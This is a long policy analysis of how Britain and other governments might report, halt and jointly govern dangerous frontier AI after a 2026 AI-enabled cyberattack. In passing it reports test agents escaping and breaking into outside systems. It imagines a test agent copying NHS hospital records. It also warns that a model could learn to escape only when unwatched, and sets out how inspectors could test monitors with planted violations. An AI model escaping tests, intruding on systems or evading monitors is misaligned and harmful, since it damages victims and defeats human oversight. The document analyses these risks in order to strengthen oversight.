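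The government has given conflicting accounts of how sure it is that AI was involved in the attack. On Monday, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools. Later in the same reply, he said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled the attack. Downing Street's written statement that day said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI tools. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that Burnham didn't say what the attack involved, or whether AI had carried it out or helped human hackers.

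The government's inference that AI was involved is therefore plausible, but it has published no evidence for it. Speed alone is weak evidence, because hackers have used ordinary automated tools for decades. Records of what the attackers typed into a model would be much stronger evidence. If they used a closed model, its developer may have such records, but no British law requires a developer to search its logs after an attack and tell the government what it finds. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, there may be no outside records.

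Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The Prime Minister's Office said the government would also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the amendment would only commit the government to reviewing whether the Bill's rules should cover its own services. So the Bill might not have required the DWP to report this attack. The DWP was already working with the NCSC, but a statutory reporting deadline would be useful if another department were slower to ask for help.

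### Who has to report, and how fast

The Bill was close to becoming law in early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that technology providers would also have to tell customers about significant incidents. Until the Bill's rules take effect, operators of essential services generally have 72 hours to report an incident under regulations from 2018, and they must report it only if it significantly affects the service.

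| | UK Bill | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of essential services, data centres, managed IT providers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Trigger | A cyber incident that has, or could have, a significant impact | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, catastrophic harm, or some dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same as California's | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
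| Deadline | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 hours for a full report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | The sector's regulator and the NCSC | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police for the 24-hour report | Department of Financial Services | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
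| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet law | In force | From 1 January 2027 | In force |

The British rule applies to victims, while the other three apply to developers. A hospital can report a break-in to its network, but it usually can't tell whether the intruder was an AI agent or which company was running it. A developer can find that out by checking its records.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the EU's definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems with a specific purpose, such as software for screening job applicants, and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. The definition therefore depends on the harm that follows. An agent that escapes a test and enters a company's network without damaging anything may not have caused a "serious incident", even though a regulator would want to study the escape.

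Two bills proposed in Congress, neither of which is law, would require AI developers to report incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days after discovering an incident to report it to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours.

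### Illustration: a test agent enters a British hospital

Suppose the British Bill is in force and a developer in California that is subject to SB 53 and RAISE is testing an unreleased agent. On Monday 1 March 2027, the agent escapes and copies appointment records from an NHS hospital in Leeds. All times are British.

The reporting deadlines don't start running on Monday, because nobody knows about the intrusion. The hospital's security staff notice it at 10:00 on Wednesday. They have until 10:00 on Thursday to send a first notice to the health regulator and the NCSC, and until 10:00 on Saturday to send the full report. Because the agent copied patients' data, the hospital would probably also have to tell the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, by the same time on Saturday. At first, therefore, the British authorities know about the break-in but not that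 an AI agent was responsible.

At 17:00 on Friday, the developer finds the intrusion in its test records. Nobody has been hurt, so the Californian and New York deadlines probably don't apply. No rule in the table makes the developer tell the hospital, the NCSC or AISI. The EU rule doesn't apply, because the hospital is in Britain and the model isn't on the European market.

If the agent had also disabled equipment and injured a patient, the developer would have to report to New York by 17:00 on Monday 8 March and to California by 20 March. If another patient were in imminent danger, California's 24-hour rule would require a report by 17:00 on Saturday 6 March. None of these rules requires the states to warn the British government. A California official could telephone the NCSC, but a British hospital's safety would then depend on that official thinking to call.

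The problem is worse if the hospital never notices, which is realistic given what happened to Anthropic's victims. The British deadlines would never start, and the developer would be the only organisation that knew. It might well tell the hospital, as Anthropic told its victims, but it could take a month to do so without breaking any reporting rule in the table.

Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to report when their model enters an outside system without permission, even if it does no harm. The developer would have 24 hours from discovering the entry to notify the system's owner and the cyber agency of the owner's country. British ministers could make this a condition of selling in Britain, but a developer with no British business could ignore it, so an American law would work better.

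Passing information between governments should be easier than getting it from companies. The October amendments to the British Bill limit sharing information internationally to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to Telecompaper. British officials could therefore still warn Washington, but they might need another route to Japan or South Korea, such as a crisis hotline.

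### Making companies look for incidents

If the reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers an incident, companies have an incentive not to look. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search 141,006 runs. A competitor that deleted its records after a week would have had nothing to report. A reporting law therefore needs to require companies to monitor their tests and keep the records. The AI kill-switch bill that Moran and Representative Ted Lieu introduced on 23 July would require companies to preserve records as well as report incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

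Heavy penalties can also discourage honesty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting and the differences between systems run by regulators and those run by other agencies. American aviation has both kinds. Airlines must report accidents to the authorities, but pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and they often avoid a penalty by doing so. AISI could take confidential reports about AI, since it understands the tests and isn't a regulator. But actual break-ins would have to be handled separately from near misses, because the owner of the affected system needs to be told to change its passwords.

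A reporting duty also has to cover tests. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) sets out a legal duty covering incidents after deployment, with stages for preparing, notifying and containing, and then strengthening defences. This duty would be useful after a criminal misuses a commercial model, but it might have missed the summer's incidents, which all happened during tests.

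If developers must report every escape, they will want to train their models not to escape. But careless training could instead produce a model that tries to escape only when it doesn't expect anyone to notice. The number of reports would fall in either case, so regulators would need outside testers to check whether fewer reports meant safer models.

### The power to stop a model

Export controls can take a frontier model off the market, and the United States has already used them. The export directive of 12 June 2026 targeted foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Reportedly Broke Into NSA Classified Systems During Test*. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the country as an export, so a company with foreign staff and customers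 may struggle to separate permitted users from forbidden ones.

The directive worked quickly but bluntly. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports that allied governments had no warning, and that government agencies, banks and large companies lost their permissions. Suddenly withdrawing a model could disable the cyber defences that depend on it. The government also can't easily use export law to make an American company stop an experiment that only American citizens can access. It would need the company's agreement, a court order based on another law, or an emergency power that it would have to stretch.

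Britain has fewer powers to stop a dangerous model. Ministers can tell departments to stop using it, and the NCSC can advise everyone else to do the same. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Italy's data protection authority used a similar power in 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. In August 2026 Britain's data protection regulator said it was monitoring the hacking incidents closely, according to ITPro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. But a model that is very good at hacking could comply fully with data protection law, so the Commissioner might have no grounds to act against it.

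In an extreme emergency, UK ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to make temporary regulations lasting up to 30 days. Nobody has used that power against an AI model, and it wouldn't apply to data centres in the United States.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers direct the organisations it regulates when national security is at risk. Ministers could presumably order an energy company to disconnect an AI agent. This would protect the energy company, but the developer could keep running the model for everyone else. That is why the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a power to halt deployment as one of Britain's gaps.

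The American proposals would apply directly to developers. Under the kill-switch bill, companies would have to be able to stop a model's operations, cut off users' access, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down completely. The Office of Representative Lieu says the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power and companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. The Homeland Security secretary could slow or shut down a covered model. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary a similar emergency power, and California's officials want the same for their state.

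The graduated steps in the kill-switch bill are its best feature. If one customer is using a model to attack hospitals, the company can suspend the account. If anyone can bypass the safeguards, the company can limit access to vetted users while engineers repair the safeguards. A complete shutdown makes sense only if these steps would be too slow or if the model is out of control. An emergency law should also let the first order take effect immediately but make it expire within days unless a court or an independent panel confirms it. Without that review, an administration could use the power to punish a company it dislikes.

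After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI could do this because it still controlled the weights. If the agents had copied those weights to outside computers, an order to OpenAI would have stopped only OpenAI's own copy.

### Why nobody can undo an open-weight release

An open-weight release deliberately puts copies of a model beyond the developer's control. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but neither the company nor a court could find every copy, so people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using and sharing them.

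A government can still make such a model harder to use by asking hosting sites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running them, which would deter many casual users. The largest models also need expensive chips that most people don't own. But these obstacles are much weaker against a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group, and they shrink as developers make smaller models more capable.

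The important decision therefore comes before the release. A developer could first offer the model on its own servers for a few months, while outsiders test it and the developer watches for misuse, and publish the weights only if no serious problems appear. A regulator could require this for models above a certain level of hacking or biological capability. Chinese developers might refuse, so governments also need to repair the software used by hospitals and power companies in the months before open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones.

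Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's security team was already using its own open-source models to contain and reconstruct the attack. A company that relied on a closed model might lose it during an attack if the developer or a government cut off access. This is a good reason to restrict only the most dangerous open-weight releases.

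### Employees who report dangers

Employees often know about a problem long before a regulator could. SB 53 protects frontier developers' staff from retaliation for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

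But those protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an agent using the internet might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of law-breaking, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal. New York's RAISE Act has no similar section, though the state's general employment law protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety.

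Legal protection also matters because companies can pressure people who leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after journalists revealed it.

British law protects workers who speak up when they reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger and that the disclosure is in the public interest. An employer can't use a confidentiality clause to prevent a protected disclosure. This law could therefore protect a Google DeepMind researcher in London who warned a manager about a dangerous model, but an OpenAI researcher in San Francisco would generally have to rely on American law.

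Reporting to an outside body is harder. Workers get the strongest protection when they report to an organisation on an official list, but the list consists mostly of regulators, and Britain has no regulator for frontier AI. AISI does not appear to be on the list. Ministers could add AISI or its parent department by order, without waiting for an AI bill.

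## Seeking agreement beyond the two countries

British law does little to help a researcher in San Francisco who wants to report a danger, and no Californian rule requires a developer to warn a hospital in Leeds. Burnham wants an international agreement partly because of gaps like these. Even a perfect arrangement between the United Kingdom and the United States would leave out the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open-weight models.

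Before Andy Burnham took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By 22 September, Burnham was telling reporters that Britain's ties with the EU, the United States and China could make it an "honest broker" on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The next day, Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham believed governments must make the biggest decisions about AI instead of leaving them to technology companies.

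### Burnham's four guardrails

On 30 November Burnham asked other governments to agree on four guardrails: control, transparency, independent verification and AI for good. He told MPs that they should be "the start of a conversation", according to the transcript Byrne published. None of them yet includes a duty, a deadline or an inspector. Governments don't build frontier models, so a government that agreed would presumably have to impose the guardrails on its developers.

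Control means that AI follows people's wishes and that people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in", in the words of the Prime Minister's Office. No known technique ensures that AI will follow people's wishes, as AISI's directors had just told Burnham, so no government can honestly promise it. A government could instead promise to make developers watch their AI agents, including those they use only for research, and be able to stop an agent quickly. An inspector could test whether a developer can stop an agent quickly by picking a running one without warning and timing the shutdown.

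An inspector could also measure how well a developer watches its agents by hiding known violations in the records its monitoring system checks. If the inspector hid 200 and the system missed 38, the measured miss rate would be 19 percent, and with a sample of that size the true rate would probably lie between about 14 and 24 percent. Governments could then agree on a maximum miss rate. The hidden violations would have to look real, because the measured rate would be too low if the system could tell that they were planted.

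Under the transparency guardrail, developers would be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents". A signatory would need a law that sets a reporting deadline and would have to pass urgent reports to any other country affected. The United States has such deadlines only in state law.

Anyone can check whether a developer met a reporting deadline when the victim has noticed the break-in. Compliance is much harder to check for incidents that only the developer could know about, and random checks would hardly help. Anthropic found six test runs with intrusions among 141,006, so an inspector who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding even one. Inspectors would therefore need to search all of a developer's records with software, and few companies would want to allow that.

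Independent verification means that outside experts can check how developers manage the risks. Burnham told MPs that these experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". A signatory would have to make each developer admit experts whom the developer had not chosen, and settle in advance what the experts could see and publish. This is the easiest guardrail to check, because each government could publish a yearly list of the models that experts examined before release, with the number of days they had and how much the developer removed from their reports.

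The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a precedent for inspecting private companies under an international agreement. It lets international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, including American ones, under rules that protect trade secrets. The American chemical industry supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it. AI developers have more to protect from inspectors than most chemical plants do, since a good idea for training a model may fit on one page, but the United States has already accepted the principle of such inspections.

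Under AI for good, the mildest-sounding of the four, the government wants AI "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors". Almost any government could claim to meet the first part by pointing to a hospital project. To meet the second, it would have to make developers vet the customers who get access to their models' strongest hacking and biology capabilities. Testers could check this by posing as suspicious customers and seeing whether the developer turned them away.

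The fourth guardrail could be the hardest to get signed. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", but a developer can't vet people who download open weights, so a strict reading would rule out publishing the weights of the most capable models. China would probably refuse, since it is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg would object as well. In September he told G20 officials that countries should not restrict open-weight models, according to Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026).

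### The Manchester Compact

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The United States chairs it in 2026 and will hand over to Britain at the leaders' summit in Miami in December. Burnham hopes members will agree on the Manchester Compact at the summit he hosts in November 2027 and wants common international principles before he introduces a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

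He also acknowledged that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before that summit. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about 4.6-fold in the eleven months between Miami and Manchester.

Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico. Brown brought the rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. One result was the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in 2009. The board can't force countries to act, so its members agree on standards, put them into their own national law, and review how well the others have done so.

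A similar arrangement would suit AI quite well, because the knowledge needed to write the standards changes too fast for a treaty. But Brown was negotiating after a crash that had hurt every country at the talks, and the American government wanted reform too. Burnham is asking for controls before the worst harm has happened, and the American government opposes new international bodies for AI.

Burnham is starting with a smaller goal. Enikos reports that Britain's first task in the G20 will be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham is also offering its expertise to other countries.

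A common testing standard might matter a great deal, because without one, two governments could test the same model honestly and reach opposite conclusions. When AISI first tested Mythos on its range "The Last Ones", the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. At that success rate, a tester who allowed only one attempt would see the model fail 70 percent of the time, while a tester who allowed ten would have a 97 percent chance of seeing at least one success. A standard could specify the number of attempts, the amount of text the model may process, and whether the developer has to switch off the safeguards.

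Governments that disagree about regulation may still agree on how to measure a model. International standards can also help a government that legislates later. World Trade Organization rules call for members to base their technical regulations for products on relevant international standards where these exist, so a British testing law that followed one would be easier to defend in a trade dispute. However, lawyers could argue about whether a model sold online counts as a product. A standard for measuring a model's hacking skill also wouldn't settle how much skill is too much, a question governments have avoided so far.

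### What Washington has said

G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September 2026. That day Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reported that a White House official had said the United States would press members not to create new oversight bodies for AI. Stan points out that the United States was not proposing rules of its own.

Canada had signalled that it would argue at the G20 meeting for a balance between innovation and public safety, and Demis Hassabis called on the officials to set up safety tests for AI. But the Americans got most of what they wanted. All the members, including China and Russia, backed a set of American-led principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

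In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), G20 ministers agreed to apply each industry's existing rules where appropriate and to limit new regulation to "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". They also called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies". In a longer accompanying statement, they affirmed that consumers would decide which AI models best met their needs. The ministers did not mention frontier models, loss of control or incident reporting.

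The principles don't bind anyone, and leaders are due to review them at the December summit, according to Forkast. Britain accepted them too, so Burnham has to build on a text his government supported three months before he announced his guardrails.

If AI starts building more capable AI without people, Burnham can call this a novel consideration under that text, because existing rules for banks or hospitals plainly won't cover it. The ministers also endorsed international standards and encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI". British diplomats could therefore present AISI's standards, though not an international inspectorate, as a way of carrying out what Trump's officials negotiated in Chapel Hill.

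Trump has been blunter than his officials. Stanciuc reports that he has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that when Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

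At talks with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). He softened his position after the talks, saying that minimal guardrails would be positive. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". There is no clear sign of a text that defines them.

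The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC about a more specific agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is a very strong precedent for Burnham's control guardrail, although a promise about military decisions puts no duty on a company that is training a new model.

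Trump's statements can be reconciled. He objects to foreigners writing rules for American companies, but he will make narrow deals with another leader if the deals leave those companies alone. Burnham seems to have noticed this distinction. He told MPs he was using "President Trump's phrase" when he spoke of guardrails, and Downing Street calls the planned agreement a compact instead of a treaty.

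He also has to guess which American view will last. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the administration was divided over AI policy while it was asking other countries to follow its lead. A concession that one official offers London in January may no longer hold by November.

### What China has said

Xi's public position is closer to Burnham's than Trump's is. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" at the White House on 24 September. He repeated this in Shenzhen. Human control is also Burnham's core principle, so the two men could already agree on a joint statement endorsing it.

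China gives up very little by accepting the sentence, however. Chinese developers already have to put many public AI services through a government security assessment, largely to control what the services say, so Beijing has no objection in principle to supervising AI companies. It is harder to say whether it would let foreign experts examine unreleased models in Hangzhou or accept limits on publishing weights. China also backed the Chapel Hill language on national sovereignty, which it could quote when refusing inspectors.

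China has been building its own group. On 16 July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will have its headquarters in China (Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south*, 2026). Brookings saw a growing divide between the United States and China in that summer's AI summits (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

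Direct talks between the United States and China have produced little written agreement. Trump and Xi signed nothing on AI when they met in May, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In Shenzhen they did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. BigGo Finance adds that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

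The chip dispute makes an agreement on safety harder to reach. Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down risky research is another way to stay ahead, and American officials can suspect a Chinese proposal of serving the same kind of advantage. This mutual suspicion is the best reason to think Britain might be useful as a neutral mediator, since it isn't close to leading the AI race. But Chinese negotiators know that Britain is an American ally and shares intelligence with Washington.

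### Other forms of agreement

Governments already work together on AI safety in several ways outside the G20, though none of these legally obliges a frontier developer to do anything.

| Form | Who is in | Who is out | What binds the members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Founded by Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States | China was not a founder | Nothing beyond their interest in cooperating |
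| UK-Australia pact | Britain and Australia | Every country with a leading developer | A memorandum of understanding |
| Work among middle powers | Britain, with France, Germany and Canada as likely partners | The United States and China | No formal agreement |
| Paris Call | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The United States, China, Google and Meta | A public promise with no deadlines |
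| UN framework | Open to all 193 member states | Nobody formally, though Washington opposes global governance of AI | Nothing yet |
| Crisis hotlines | The United States and China have discussed one | Britain has no part in that channel | Willingness to answer |

The network of institutes is the most useful of these for the standards that AISI is about to publish. Its members have run tests together and compared results, which is how testers discover that their methods differ. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the absence of "safety" and "security" from the name may help keep American officials involved. The institutes have no power to make companies take the tests they agree on.

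Britain signed the pact with Australia on 25 May 2026. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share research findings and information about what frontier models can do, develop good practice in testing, and possibly exchange staff. Australia has no leading developer, so it can't offer AISI any models, but it gives Britain another competent tester and an ally in later negotiations. In return, Australia gains from AISI's experience. A pact like this is quick to agree, but it has the same weakness as the American partnership, because AISI's contracts with developers may limit what it can share.

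The "middle powers" idea came from Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary. She said in April that Britain would work with countries such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, to help shape a technology that the United States and China dominate. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that many countries took an interest in AISI after it tested Mythos. Kendall insisted that this cooperation should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, home to the five companies that control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Two months later the American export order cut foreign users off from Fable 5, and Manthorpe describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States.

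Companies signed the Paris Call of 9 November alongside governments. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. A developer can therefore refuse a test by saying it isn't appropriate. The list of signatories is more encouraging than the text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their own government had not, so American companies will at least make promises to foreign governments without waiting for the White House.

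António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, made the most ambitious proposal when he called on 23 November for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His deadline falls in the same month as the Manchester summit. The UN is the only body discussed here in which nearly every country has a seat, including those that use AI but will never build a frontier model. It is also slow, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the idea. Washington is likely to resist, since Kratsios told the UN in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

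Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, has urged governments to set up crisis hotlines. The nearest thing to one is the channel Trump and Xi discussed in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes it as agreed, while Mills reports only that the two sides would keep talking and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents. The US trade representative said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", so the channel may not be working yet.

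A hotline is cheap, and governments that distrust each other can still want one. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a quick call could persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. But the other side may refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials also can't use a hotline to warn of an escaped agent if no developer has told them about it.

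A treaty could go further. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments agreed a convention that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The Soviet Union had kept quiet about the accident for two days while radioactive material drifted over Scandinavia, which made the purpose of a duty to notify clear. The incidents of summer 2026 were much less serious, but they also crossed from one organisation to another before the victims knew.

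### Washington first or a wider group first

Britain could try to agree terms with Washington and then invite other countries to join. The best argument for this is that an agreement can secure access to laboratories only in the countries that sign it. Most of the leading developers are American, so an American signature could cover most of the world's strongest closed models at once. Signing up twenty countries without frontier developers would not place an expert at OpenAI. The White House also showed in September that a request from one of its offices can interrupt AISI's access.

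The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for something similar in June, when they called for a coalition led by the United States to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Their companies have an obvious interest in dealing with one friendly government instead of thirty. Their support also matters because they would have to admit the inspectors.

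Tax policy provides another warning, because American pressure removed the most important companies from a widely supported agreement. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for large multinational companies. Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, and Congress then considered a tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American firms. By June the G7 had agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the rules.

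If Britain starts with Washington, the most reluctant government sets the terms. Trump might accept common test methods and a hotline. He is much less likely to accept foreign experts inside American laboratories, the guardrail that would do most to show whether developers comply with the other three. Britain could spend ten months negotiating and get a weaker text than the accord that six American companies have already signed.

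Alternatively, Britain could build a wider group and invite the United States later. The argument for this is market size. Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together have roughly 760 million people, about eleven times as many as Britain alone, and most of them live in rich countries. A company willing to give up the British market to avoid a 14-day test would be much more reluctant to give up all six.

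A wider group could also start now, because its members wouldn't need US permission to use the same incident form, recognise each other's tests or write testing into government contracts. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) makes a related case for pooling technology with countries that share Britain's needs, and credits AISI with giving Britain "international standing that capital cannot buy". If the White House withheld models again, the group's members could complain together, and each would have less to fear from retaliation.

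In November 2025, G20 leaders adopted a declaration in Johannesburg that included language on AI, although the United States took no part, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But the leaders linked AI to development and digital equity, which did not commit anyone to open a laboratory to inspection. Agreeing to inspect American companies would be much harder without the United States.

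There is a stronger case for going to Washington first on access but for working with a wider group on almost everything else, so Britain can divide the work that way. It could ask Washington for two narrow promises: to warn other governments when an American model breaks into systems in their countries, and to set a time limit on any request to withhold a model from AISI. Neither promise needs a new body or a global rule, so both fit what Trump's officials have said they can accept. Meanwhile, the middle powers could adopt AISI's standards and prepare common conditions for buying AI.

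Washington might see the wider group as an attempt to gang up on American companies and respond with tariffs, as it has threatened to do over digital taxes. Britain could reduce that risk by keeping the group open to the United States from the start and basing its tests on methods CAISI helped to write. Burnham should also set himself a deadline of summer 2027. If the White House has not put either promise in writing by then, he will still have a few months to finish an agreement with the countries that want one.
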